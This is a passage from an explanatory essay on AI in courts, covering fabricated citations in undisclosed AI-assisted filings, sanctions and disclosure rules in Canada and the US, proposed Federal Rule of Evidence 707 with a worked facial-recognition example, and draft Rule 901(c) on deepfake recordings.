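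Undisclosed AI use usually comes to light through a *fabricated citation*, a reference to a case or source that does not exist. In the Federal Court's *Hussein v. Minister of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship* (2025), a family's lawyer relied on several such cases and did not comply when the court told him to explain. He admitted only after a fourth direction that he had used Visto.ai, an AI tool made for immigration practitioners, without checking its output, according to Gardiner Roberts' *Costs to be awarded in immigration proceeding*.

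Justice Diner hopes that opposing lawyers will do most of the checking, and sometimes they do. In the Federal Court's *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025), the company asked the court to remove the papers of a former employee, Munchang Choi, who was representing himself. Opponents have a reason to look up every case, since finding a fake one can win them the motion. That reason is weaker when the opponent is also short of money or has no lawyer.

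A judge can also ask filers whether they used AI. Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, quotes the 2026 decision in *Okogun*, in which a man without a lawyer had cited cases that do not exist. At the hearing, the judge asked whether he had used AI to prepare his materials, and he said yes. In British Columbia's Provincial Court, filers must disclose the extent of their AI use when a judge asks, and they risk costs, dismissal or contempt proceedings if they don't. Asking takes a few seconds, but a judge needs some reason to ask, and many immigration cases in the Federal Court never reach a hearing.

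When a filer doesn't admit to using AI, the judge may infer it from mistakes in the filing. In *Arora*, a 2026 case against the Canadian National Railway, the associate judge found that reliance on generative AI was the only logical explanation for the invented cases, according to Canadian Lawyer. The inference is weaker when the mistakes are subtler. In another case (Ontario Superior Court of Justice, 2026), a lawyer's brief cited real cases with correct references but quoted passages that appear in none of them. The judge suggested that this might be the next generation of AI errors, but the lawyer denied using AI.

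Checking quotations takes longer than checking that a case exists, and courts have little time. According to Crampton, the Federal Court's immigration workload has increased by 500% with no additional judges. The British Columbia Court of Appeal told Canadian Lawyer that submissions prepared with AI tend to be longer and harder to authenticate. In US federal courts, Shah and Levy found that cases brought by people without lawyers generated 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days in mid-2025 than before ChatGPT. That rise reflects both more cases and more docket entries in each case.

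The AI-text detector that Shah and Levy used flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when hardly anyone could have used a chatbot. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* calls detection software a suspect research method, but that near-zero result is a fairly good answer to the criticism when the aim is to estimate the share of complaints written with AI.

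A detector score is a much worse basis for accusing a particular person. Suppose the Federal Court ran all 28,000 filings through the detector, and 19,600 of them contained no AI text. At one false alarm in 800, the court would wrongly flag about 25 filers who wrote every word themselves, several times the number who made a declaration. The true false-alarm rate could be several times higher, because the estimate rests on a single false alarm. Even a correct flag wouldn't prove a breach, because the detector examines only the finished text, while the Canadian duty depends on how the text was produced, including whether AI merely suggested a change that a human then chose to make. A filer accused because of a score has little to cross-examine, and saved drafts would be better evidence for either side.

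### Counting the fabricated citations

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database that had grown to 2,334 cases worldwide by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

That figure counts court decisions, not fake citations or penalties, so a warning counts the same as a fine. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on invented content, plus a few in which nobody confirmed the AI use. It leaves out fakes that no court noticed and those that a lawyer quietly withdrew after an opponent spotted them. Its coverage of the United States is strongest because American court records are easiest to search, so comparing countries would mostly show how open their records are.

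Narrower counts cover Canada and the UK. *How 249 Canadian courts and tribunals are addressing AI use* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reports 186 Canadian decisions flagging fictitious citations by early July 2026, up from more than 111 in March. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reached 100 cases in October, including suspected cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched the judgments published in England and Wales in 2026 and found at least 25 cases with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026).

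Even a court that finds a fake often doesn't learn where it came from. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, went through Charlotin's entries for US lawyers in October and found that he had recorded the tool as "implied" or "unidentified" in 466 of 587.

Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, and his numbers for 2026 have been falling. He logged 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, though the latest counts may still grow as he finds more decisions. He largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline, which is plausible. Fewer made-up cases help anyone who reads briefs, but they also leave courts with fewer clues to undisclosed AI use, since most of the filers above were caught because a chatbot made up a case. A falling count doesn't mean that more people are disclosing, and the share of US complaints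 flagged as AI text was still rising in early 2026.

### Punishment for saying nothing

Courts have begun to treat silence as a wrong in itself, though so far only where the filing was also bad. The lawyer in *Hussein* argued that the invented cases had made no difference because his legal argument stood without them. The judge rejected this because the lawyer had been required to declare the AI use and a human had to verify the output. Courts do not ordinarily award costs in Canadian immigration cases, but she found special reasons to do so, and in June 2025 she ordered him to pay $100 personally. It was the Federal Court's first such order, and Crampton called it a signal. It is probably a weak deterrent, since the lawyer would likely have charged more than $100 to check the citations.

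In July 2025 a Federal Court judge removed Choi's motion papers in an employment dispute from the file and ordered Choi, who is not a lawyer, to pay the company $500, according to Schofield (2025), *Federal Court judge strikes SRL's submission in employment dispute*. The judge called the undeclared use of AI in court documents "a serious matter", particularly when they cite non-existent authorities. An earlier labour board decision had already made Choi aware of the duty to declare AI use, so he could not claim ignorance, according to Perley-Robertson, Hill & McDougall's *Mitigating Artificial Intelligence Risks Through Workplace Policies*.

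American judges have punished lawyers for hiding AI's role in their errors. Mealey's' *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California found that a lawyer had tried to conceal AI's role in his errors and had failed to disclose that this had happened three times, not once. The judge treated this as bad faith, imposed a $2,500 sanction and ordered the lawyer to file a declaration in every case in which he appears. In June 2026, in *Lnu v. Blanche*, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practice before it for six months. Vaquill AI quotes the court as saying that lesser sanctions might have been enough if the lawyers had disclosed the AI use and apologised when they moved to correct their filing. The duty to be candid about a mistake differs from a duty to announce AI use in advance,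 but the practical lesson for filers is similar.

Every one of these cases involved an inaccurate filing, so the people penalized for not disclosing AI use were already in trouble for something else. A lawyer who drafts with a chatbot, checks everything and doesn't disclose it breaks the Canadian rule just as the lawyer in *Hussein* did, but she runs almost no risk of a penalty.

### Why honest filers say nothing

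Many filers have probably never heard of the duty. Macintosh Zheng looked for AI policies at 249 Canadian courts and tribunals in July 2026 and found that 19 required disclosure and 167 had no policy. A lawyer who usually appears before the 230 that don't require disclosure could practise for years without encountering such a rule. Someone who sues once, without a lawyer, is even less likely to find it. The Federal Court applies the same standard to both. In *Okogun*, the judge explained that the obligation to protect the integrity of proceedings does not depend on whether a party has a lawyer.

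Others know the rule but can't tell whether it covers them. UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court* (2026) points out that many US orders don't distinguish generative AI from AI in general. Lexis and Westlaw have used AI to rank search results for decades, so a lawyer who uses them may unknowingly have something to disclose under an order that covers any "use of AI".

Even the Canadian rule, one of the more careful ones, is unclear in some cases. Under its text, the pharmacist's lawyer had nothing to declare after his research with Lexis+ AI. Justice Diner takes a stricter view in his video, where he says a filer who asks generative AI for the leading cases must declare it, even if a human then confirms that the cases exist. He suggests asking whether AI is doing something the filer would previously have done or given to a junior colleague. But he also says the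 duty does not extend to legal research software. Lexis+ AI is both generative AI and legal research software, so a conscientious lawyer who watched the whole video could reasonably decide either way.

Another reason for silence is the fear that a declaration will count against the filer. The Federal Court has promised to draw no adverse inference, but that promise binds only the judge. Crampton has said he wants the other side to check the citations much more carefully once they know AI was used. That is a sensible purpose for the rule, but it also gives filers a reason not to disclose.

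Other reviewers' comments about AI may deepen the worry. Sookman collects decisions in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal gave no weight to ChatGPT answers offered as evidence. The province's workers' compensation appeal tribunal warned one worker that AI-written submissions are often easy to spot, needlessly long and poorly argued, although he won his appeal. Those tribunals objected to unreliable evidence and bad drafting, not to disclosure, but a person without a lawyer can hardly be expected to see the distinction. Experiments have since measured how much using AI can count against someone.

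Macintosh Zheng recommends that every court requiring disclosure promise not to hold it against the filer, because some litigants may otherwise stay silent. He also recommends giving people a way to correct errors. British Columbia's Property Assessment Appeal Board tells parties to correct the record as soon as they find an error, but he found almost no other policy that explains what to do in that situation.

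## AI output offered as evidence: the proposed federal Rule 707

The pharmacist's accountant will testify as an expert, so the judge can make him explain the model that sorted the insurance claims. Suppose he falls ill before the trial and his assistant testifies instead. She loaded the 60,000 claims and ran the model, but she doesn't know how it works. If she reads out the same totals, it is unclear whether anyone has to show that the model is reliable.

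The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has been studying AI for three years. Its proposed Rule 707 covers *acknowledged AI evidence*, meaning evidence that the party offering it openly presents as AI output. A separate draft rule, 901(c), covers suspected deepfakes.

### How AI output gets past Rule 702

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert opinions. The party calling the expert must show the judge that four things are more likely true than not: the expert's specialised knowledge will help the jury (or the judge, if there is no jury), the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, the methods behind it are reliable, and the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judges often decide this at a pre-trial *Daubert* hearing, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, where they can ask who has tested a method and how often it goes wrong.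 An expert who passes still faces cross-examination at trial.

If the expert relied on AI, the same test covers the AI. But in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, committee chair Furman (2026) describes two ways for AI output to reach a jury without an expert. A party can offer it through a lay witness, who claims no expertise, or with a written certificate and no witness. Rule 701 stops lay witnesses from giving opinions that need specialised knowledge, but the accountant's assistant gives no opinion when she truthfully testifies that she entered the claims and the AI produced these totals.

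The rule against hearsay doesn't help much either. Hearsay is, roughly, a statement made outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof that the statement is true. Courts distrust it because nobody could cross-examine the speaker. The federal rules define the speaker as a person, and in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015) the Ninth Circuit held that a location pin placed automatically by Google Earth was not hearsay, since a program had made the assertion. The committee reaches a similar result from the rule's purpose, because the remedy for hearsay is to question the speaker in court, and nobody can question a machine.

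The rules on authenticity do apply. Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing it and showing that it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person certify this in writing instead of testifying. The standard of proof is low, because the judge asks only whether a reasonable jury could find that the item is what the party says it is. A judge who thinks there is a 40% chance that a program is accurate could still admit its output if she thought reasonable jurors could disagree with her, whereas Rule 702 would require her to exclude it.

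Rule 902(13) also requires the party offering a computer record to give the opponent written notice and a chance to inspect the record and its certificate. The opponent therefore knows to expect a computer record, but the certificate need not mention AI. The committee made clear when it wrote the rule that the opponent may still object that the output is unreliable, but no rule clearly states what the offering party must then prove.

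### The text published in August 2025

The committee drafted a new rule instead of amending Rule 702. It had changed Rule 702 as recently as 2023, and a passage about machines would have been awkwardly specific in a rule that covers every kind of expert. The judiciary released the draft for public comment in August 2025. The draft's main sentence, quoted in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), covers machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert and that would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The court may admit such evidence only if it meets Rule 702's four requirements. The published text exempted the output of "simple scientific instruments" and did not require notice.

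Under this text, the billing company could have made the pharmacist prove that the claims model was reliable, even though only the assistant testified. The pharmacist could have tried to do so with written test results, since the text didn't require an expert.

### What the comments objected to

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counts more than 70 written comments in the agenda book for its May meeting. Of the 59 that arrived by the February deadline, 3 supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

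Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers' Scrutiny* (2026) reported that five witnesses testified at the first hearing, on 15 January 2026, and that lawyers were sceptical. The legal news site Above the Law remarked that plaintiffs' class-action lawyers and companies' in-house lawyers, who rarely agree, had both objected. After the second hearing, on 29 January, Overly (2026) reported in *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It* that the opposition was the most extensive so far, but thought it constructive enough that it might improve the rule's chances.

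Some opponents called the rule premature. Elizabeth Shapiro, representing the Justice Department, told the committee in May that parties offering AI evidence without an expert remained a problem for the future. The department would prefer no Rule 707 because it believes judges can already demand an expert under Rule 611, which gives them general control over how parties present evidence. Other critics expected the rule to cause too much satellite litigation (side disputes that take time away from the main case), according to Lexvisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026).

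The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties are already offering AI evidence without an expert, especially in criminal cases. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, told the committee that defenders already see such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, software that copies the contents of phones. A plain copy may need no expert, but she wanted a different test once someone feeds the copy into an AI tool that finds patterns or infers relationships between people. Andrea Roth, a Berkeley law professor who has advised the committee throughout, said a judge could currently admit such a conclusion through a lay witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny.

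Both sides have an interest in the rule, since prosecutors would carry much of its burden and the defenders' clients would get much of its benefit. But a lack of court rulings is weak support for the department's position. Judges usually rule on evidence when somebody objects, and a defence lawyer who doesn't know that AI chose the "key contacts" on a chart has little reason to object. Rule 611 wouldn't require anyone to tell her. It also gives judges a power but no standard for using it, so two judges could reasonably treat the same chart differently.

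Most commenters thought the term "machine-generated" too broad, because it could cover faxes, emails and ordinary phone copies. Others thought the rule too weak, and worried that describing how to admit AI output without an expert might encourage lawyers to try. *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a law firm and policy centre that promotes free enterprise, praises the rule's aim but argues that its text would probably bring more unreliable evidence into trials.

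Another group didn't want to borrow Rule 702 at all. Written testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' packet for the first hearing quotes a submission arguing that readers should not have to translate "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into terms that suit models and algorithms. The committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, who drafts its proposals, answered that a separate test would subject the same AI output to two standards, one when an expert presents it and another when nobody does. His objection seems right, because a party could then choose the easier standard. But "reliable principles and methods" gives judges little guidance on what to ask of a neural network, and the published text left them to work that out.

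Commenters also wanted the rule to require notice. The committee had earlier addressed notice only in its explanatory note, partly because of concerns at the Justice Department.

### The redraft of May 2026

The committee accepted several of these criticisms. At its meeting on 7 May it considered three versions of a new text, which differ mainly in when a party needs an expert.

| Version | What the judge needs before admitting AI output | Whether an expert must testify at trial |
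|---|---|---|
| Published text, August 2025 | Proof of the four requirements, with no expert specified | No |
| Redraft, Version One | An expert to establish reliability | No |
| Redraft, Version Two | Ordinarily an expert; other proof in exceptional circumstances | No |
| Redraft, Version Three | An expert to establish reliability | Yes |

Version Three would in effect merge Rule 707 into Rule 702. Committee members preferred Version Two, whose text Furman gives in full. It applies when a party offers a product of artificial intelligence without an expert and the evidence would fall under Rule 702 if a witness testified to it. The party must establish that the evidence

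1. will help the jury or judge;
2. rests on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods; and
4. reflects a reliable application of them to the facts of the case.

These are Rule 702's requirements, reworded to leave out the human expert. The committee's note adds that judges should consider whether the training data represent the people involved in the case, whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions, whether it keeps records that let others reproduce or audit the output, and whether people independent of the developer have evaluated it. The party offering the output must establish all this on the ordinary civil standard, more likely than not. A separate proposal to amend Rule 104(a) would write that standard into the rules as the default.

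The redraft defines AI in the words of a 2020 federal statute, as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that humans define. The Justice Department pointed out that it uses a different definition, and that many tools in court combine AI with other technology. The redraft also replaces the exception for simple instruments with an exemption for facts that a court can accept without proof because nobody could reasonably dispute them, such as a distance on Google Maps. Shapiro called this test very subjective. Roth expected courts to settle on which technologies qualify after a period of transition.

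Under the redraft's notice clause, a party that intends to offer AI output must tell the opposing party early enough to give it a fair chance to respond. Telling only the judge would not be enough, and if the opponent gets no reasonable notice, the evidence is inadmissible. The party must also prove to the judge, normally before trial, that the output meets the four requirements. The redraft doesn't require anyone to tell the jury that AI was involved, although that will often be obvious from the evidence.

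Notice need not be in writing. Roth wanted an exception for good cause, because a defendant may not know before trial that an expert will be necessary. But when the committee discussed the notice clause in its draft deepfake rule, Shapiro predicted that judges would routinely excuse criminal defendants from it, since judges are reluctant to make defendants reveal their strategy. If judges did the same under Rule 707, the notice requirement would mostly protect defendants, and prosecutors could still be surprised.

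### A face match, step by step

Suppose a camera films a shop robbery. The police run a still through a facial-recognition program, which compares it with two million driving-licence photos. One man's photo ranks first, with a similarity score of 0.92. The prosecutor wants the technician who ran the search to show the jury the result, but she can describe only the steps she took, not how the program produced it.

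The redraft would apply to this match. The program makes a prediction for a purpose that people chose, so it counts as AI, and the technician is not an expert. A human examiner who compared the two photos feature by feature and declared a match would normally have to satisfy Rule 702. The prosecutor could argue that ordinary witnesses identify faces all the time, but the program compares measurements it learned from a great many photos, which is much closer to the examiner's work than to a neighbour recognising a man he has known for years. The match is also open to reasonable dispute, unlike a distance on a map.

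The prosecutor must then notify the defence. If the defence lawyer first hears of the match on the morning of the trial, the judge should exclude it, however accurate the program is. The notice clause requires a party to announce only its intention to offer the evidence, so a one-line notice that the government will offer a facial-recognition result might satisfy it. But the committee also wants judges to consider whether the opponent has received enough information about how and why the system works, comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. A prosecutor who gives only a one-line notice would therefore have trouble at the next stage.

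At that stage, the judge asks whether the evidence meets the four requirements. The score makes it harder to show that the match will help the jury, because 0.92 measures similarity on the program's own scale and jurors may well take it for a 92% chance that the defendant is the robber. To assess the facts and data, the judge would look at the quality of the still and whether the program learned from enough photos of people like the defendant. An independent test with sharp, front-facing portraits is weak evidence of how well the method works on a grainy picture taken from above a shop door.

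The fourth requirement, reliable application, could decide the matter. If the program wrongly matches one pair of photos in 100,000 at this score, a search of two million photos would produce about 20 wrong matches. If the robber is also in the database and the program finds him, 21 people match, and without other evidence each has about a 5% chance of being the robber. Ranking first raises that chance, but the judge can't know by how much without a test of how often the top match is right. If the technician prints only the top result, the jury won't learn about the other 20.

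The technician can't address any of this, so the prosecutor will ordinarily need an expert. The committee expects that parties usually won't be able to meet the standards without one. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests with a low error rate. If no expert can explain how the neural network recognised this face, the committee says the judge should in most cases exclude the output unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and studies show that it rarely errs. Since hardly anyone can trace how a modern neural network reached a particular result, validation studies will probably matter more than explanations in most of these disputes.

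Suppose the prosecutor brings an engineer from the vendor to the pre-trial hearing, along with an independent test on similar footage, and the judge admits the match. Under Version Two, the engineer then doesn't have to testify at trial. Roth read the text as allowing an expert to satisfy the judge in other ways, perhaps by affidavit. The jury might then see the match with only the technician on the stand, and the defence would have nobody to cross-examine about the other 20 people.

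The committee knows that this is a weakness. The defence could call its own expert, introduce error data, or show that the program has given inconsistent results. The committee also suggests that judges consider a limiting instruction, telling jurors that machine-generated evidence is subject to error and that they should not assume it is reliable merely because a machine produced it. This seems a weak substitute for questioning the engineer, because jurors would learn that machines make mistakes but not whether this match is correct. Version Three would have kept the engineer in court, but every party with a well-tested tool would have had to pay an expert to appear.

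To use the notice, the defence lawyer may also need access to the program, which vendors do not always give. The committee tells judges to consider whether opponents and independent evaluators can get that access, for example through research licences, but the redraft doesn't require such access.

Rule 707 would not apply if the prosecutor never offered the match as evidence. The police could put the man's photo in a line-up, a shop assistant could pick him out, and the prosecutor could present only that identification to the jury. The redraft would not require anyone to be told that a facial-recognition program had chosen him as the suspect.

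### Treating AI statements as hearsay

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor who writes about evidence, favours treating AI statements as hearsay. The federal definition of hearsay covers only a person's statements, so courts would have to read it more broadly or the committee would have to change it. But the rule against hearsay would then exclude AI statements by default, and lawyers and judges already know how its exceptions work.

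The program's result in the robbery case amounts to an out-of-court statement that the two photos show the same man. The prosecutor wants the jury to believe it, so it would be hearsay, and she would need an exception. The business records exception fits badly because the police made this record to investigate a crime, and courts are wary of records prepared with a trial in mind. The public records exception largely excludes police findings that prosecutors offer against a defendant.

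That leaves Rule 807, the residual exception, which covers statements that have sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness and are more probative than any other evidence the party could reasonably obtain. The prosecutor would still have to argue about the program's accuracy, with less guidance than Rule 707's four requirements give. She would probably lose if a human examiner could compare the photos instead. She could also call a face-comparison expert who relied on the program, because experts may rely on hearsay if others in their field reasonably would. Rule 702 would then apply, and the defence could cross-examine the expert.

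On this match, Bellin's approach looks stricter than the redraft and comes close to Version Three. It could also give better notice. Rule 807 requires written notice that includes the substance of the statement and the name of whoever made it, so the prosecutor would presumably have to name the program.

Judges who treated AI statements as hearsay would still need to separate them from the readings of a clock or a thermometer, so the problem of definition remains. A party can usually answer a hearsay objection to a person's statement by bringing the speaker to court, but the closest substitute for an AI is the engineer, who didn't make the statement. Hearsay also covers only statements offered for their truth, so the prosecutor could offer the match merely to explain why the police went to the man's house, and the jury would still hear it. The redraft of Rule 707 might have the same gap.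 An expert's opinion usually matters only if it is true, so a prosecutor who offered the match just to explain the visit would say she was offering no opinion.

### Decisions in May, June and October

On 7 May the committee agreed that the redraft would need a second round of public comment but decided not to start one yet. It unanimously chose to continue in the autumn at a small conference with AI specialists and practising lawyers, concentrating on Version Two. In June the Standing Committee, which decides whether proposals go out for comment, received Rule 707 for information only.

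The delay is long because rulemaking is slow. Furman told members in May that the deepfake rule could not take effect before 1 December 2028 even if they published it that summer, so a rule published in the summer of 2027 would presumably take effect in December 2029 at the earliest. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) likewise put Rule 707 more than three years away at best, and suggested that the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule. That would depend on someone counting the cases in which lawyers didn't know to object.

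The symposium was scheduled for 15 October 2026, in Boston according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. The committee had planned a morning panel of AI experts, a second panel of civil and criminal litigators, and an afternoon for its own discussion. Two earlier symposia had mostly taught members how AI works, and this one was meant to collect criticism of drafts. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a group on the corporate defence side, describes the purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether Rule 707 and the deepfake rule are necessary and, if so, how to make them workable for litigants and companies.

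Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes AI rulemaking as stuck, with lawyers and judges protesting. The committee normally reports on its autumn meeting to the Standing Committee, which next meets on 5 January 2027. Until the committee acts, a lawyer who wants to block the technician's testimony has to persuade the judge that Rule 702 applies to her by analogy, or rely on the judge's general powers.

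### State courts

State courts often copy the federal evidence rules, so a federal delay can delay state rules too. The Colorado Supreme Court (2025) put the Rule 707 proposal on its evidence committee's agenda for December 2025, and the Vermont Judiciary has listed it for discussion along with Judge Rakoff's ruling on Heppner's chatbot documents. No state appears to have enacted an equivalent rule.

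Connecticut has come closest. In June 2026 its judges began requiring lawyers and people without lawyers to independently verify any citations, legal authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Filers who ignore the requirement risk sanctions that could end their case. The requirement gives some protection against careless use, but much less against a party who has checked the output and wrongly believes it, which is when an opponent's expert would help most.

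Ontario may have a rule before the US federal courts do. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, reported on 3 November that the committee expected to have the text that month.

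## AI use that a party does not announce: expert reports and suspected fakes

Proposed Rule 707 covers AI output that a party presents as AI output. But an expert may rely on a chatbot without mentioning it, and someone who fakes a recording with AI will not disclose it. Such a recording is *unacknowledged AI evidence*, which is evidence that AI made or altered but a party presents as something else.

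### An expert who could not recall his prompt

In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute, a son complained that his aunt, the trustee, should have sold a rental property in the Bahamas in 2004 but kept it until 2022. His expert used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot in calculating his losses. According to *AI in the Courtroom*, the expert could not say what he had typed into Copilot, what sources it had used or how it worked.

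ABA Journal's *When queried by judge, chatbot had less faith in its output* reports that Judge Jonathan Schopf himself put a question about an investment's value to Copilot on three computers and got $949,070, $948,209 and $951,000. The court also asked Copilot whether its calculations were reliable enough for use in court. Both tests are weak evidence about reliability. The three figures differ by only about 0.3%, and even identical figures could all have been wrong. A chatbot's opinion of its own accuracy is also a poor guide. A stronger objection to the calculation is that, without the prompt, the trustee's lawyer could not repeat it or look for a mistake in it.

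Besides addressing this expert's failings, the judge in the Saratoga County Surrogate's Court's *In re Weber* (2024) held that lawyers have an affirmative duty to disclose AI-generated evidence before they offer it. Bond, Schoeneck & King's *Garbage In, Garbage Out* (2024) quotes the passage, which adds that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, where a judge decides whether specialists generally accept the method behind it.

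On its face, the *Weber* ruling applies only in New York's Surrogate's Courts, which handle wills and estates, as Rivkin Radler's *Courts Beginning to Set Standards for Evidence Relying upon Artificial Intelligence* points out. The judge also found the expert unreliable on other grounds, so other courts can treat the part about AI as unnecessary to the result. But his definition of AI, quoted in Mondaq's *Does Counsel Have a Duty to Disclose to a Surrogate's Court*, covers any "computational mechanism to simulate human intelligence", including document generation and legal research. Under that definition, the pharmacist's accountant might owe the same disclosure for the model that sorted 60,000 claims and for the chatbot that tidied his English. New York's 2026 policy against disclosure in court papers does not affect *Weber*, because the policy does not cover evidence.

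### Invented sources under penalty of perjury

*Kohls v. Ellison*, decided in January 2025 by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, concerned a state law against deepfakes meant to hurt a candidate or sway an election. Minnesota's attorney general defended the law with a declaration from Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and an expert on AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), Hancock had left the word "cite" in brackets as a reminder to add references, then asked GPT-4o to turn his bullet points into paragraphs. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with references it had made up.

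Judge Laura Provinzino accepted that the mistake was innocent, and she did not fault Hancock for using AI. He stood by every point the invented articles were supposed to support. She still excluded the whole declaration and refused to let the state file a corrected one, because Hancock had signed it under penalty of perjury and citing invented articles "shatters his credibility with this Court". She admitted the declaration of the state's other expert, on much the same subject.

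Disclosing the use of GPT-4o would not have saved the declaration. It might have prompted the attorney general's lawyers to look up the cited articles before filing, which they evidently had not done, since the law's challengers found the problem. Judge Provinzino suggested a way to get the same benefit, writing that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now require lawyers to ask their witnesses whether they used AI and how they verified its output. The expert would then disclose the AI use to the lawyer without having to tell the judge.

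Asking experts whether they used AI wouldn't always reveal its involvement, because they could truthfully say no if a lawyer had used it to help prepare their reports. In a federal case in Washington State, described in NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI ‘Hallucinated’ Citations* (2026), the judge excluded an expert's report as unreliable under Rule 702 because it contained invented citations. The plaintiff's lawyer eventually conceded that she had helped to prepare the expert reports and that the citations came from two AI tools she didn't know how to use. The experts apparently had not checked them.

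### What an expert already has to explain

Goldman argues in *Expert Witness Used Generative AI to Prepare His Report* that the court in *Weber* needed no special rule for AI. An expert who computes investment returns in a spreadsheet probably has to hand it over so that the other side can check the assumptions, and an expert who gets the number from a chatbot should have to hand over the prompts for the same reason.

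The written rules mostly support him. In US federal civil cases, a hired expert's report must give the basis and reasons for each opinion and the facts or data the expert considered. The more specific code of conduct for expert witnesses in Canada's Federal Court requires the report to summarise the method, including any tests or investigations the expert relied on, give the qualifications of whoever carried them out, and list the literature behind the opinion. Both rules cover the accountant's model without mentioning AI, because his figure for lost income depends on it. Giving the model's version and its error rate on similar claims would serve the same purpose as giving a person's qualifications. Neither rule clearly covers his use of a chatbot to tidy his English.

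US rules generally protect drafts of an expert's report from the other side, which complicates disclosure of the expert's AI chats. A chat in which the expert asked for smoother wording looks like part of a draft, but in *Weber* the chat was part of the calculation. Many chats will contain both, and an expert who wants to hide the calculations can call the whole chat drafting.

An adequate statement from the accountant would name the model and its version, describe the data he gave it and say which of his opinions depend on the result. It would also report his checks in enough detail for the billing company's expert to repeat them. Suppose he drew 400 of the 60,000 claims at random, coded them by hand and found that the model had got 8 wrong. That 2% error rate suggests about 1,200 errors in the whole set, with a plausible range of roughly 600 to 2,300 given the sample size. He should also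 say whether the errors mostly raised or lowered the pharmacist's calculated losses, since errors in both directions may nearly cancel out. The judge can then decide how much weight to give the figure.

### How a recording gets before a jury

Experts have to show how they reached their conclusions, but a recording doesn't come with an explanation of how it was made. Suppose the pharmacist's claim against the billing company goes to a jury, and the company offers a voicemail in which a voice like hers tells the company to use the higher-paying codes because nobody ever checks. She says she didn't leave the message.

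Rule 901's low standard for authenticity applies, so the company needs little more than testimony from an office manager who has talked to her on the phone for years and recognises the voice. This worked reasonably well when imitating a voice convincingly took rare skill. Now free or cheap software can clone a voice from recordings, and a good clone will fool people who know the voice.

The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026) includes a memo by Daniel Capra, the committee's reporter, on cases involving suspected fakes. In *Burnley v. Valentin*, a 2026 case in a Virginia federal court, one side said a recorded phone call was a deepfake. The judge held a hearing and accepted the recording because a witness knew the speaker's voice. Capra thinks a witness recognizing the voice is too low a standard when a deepfake is a real possibility.

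New York's highest court went the other way in February 2026, holding by four votes to three in *Matter of M.S.*, a family court case, that nobody had properly authenticated videos that appeared to show child abuse. The majority stressed that the videos had been in the custody of someone with technical skill. It gave no weight to the furniture matching the real room, since most fakes start from real pictures of real places. The dissenters objected that a party could now block any video by calling it a deepfake, without any evidence.

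### Draft Rule 901(c), applied to the voicemail

The draft takes a middle course. Quinn Emanuel's *Adapting the Rules of Evidence for the Age of AI* (2025) traces it to a proposal by Paul Grimm and Maura Grossman. Under the text Furman sets out, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must first present evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication. If the challenger does so, the item is admissible only if the party offering it shows the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

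| What the pharmacist brings | Rule 901 now | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|
| "Anyone can clone a voice" | The jury hears the voicemail | The jury hears the voicemail |
| A sworn statement that she never left it | The jury hears it | Depends on whether the judge finds the statement sufficient |
| The sworn statement, plus phone records showing no call | The jury probably still hears it | The jury hears it only if the company persuades the judge that it is genuine |

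The middle row is the hard one. At the committee's May meeting, Judge Furman thought a sworn denial might be enough, while Capra said the judge would have to find it sufficient and a simple claim of fakery would not be enough. Accepting any sworn denial would let anyone willing to sign one pass the first step, but requiring more would stop an honest person who has no phone records or money for an expert. Federal judges seem inclined to be lenient. In a survey about what they would require before looking into a deepfake claim, 42% of the 679 who described a standard wanted some minimal evidence, such as an affidavit, 35% would accept a reasoned argument, and only 3% wanted an expert.

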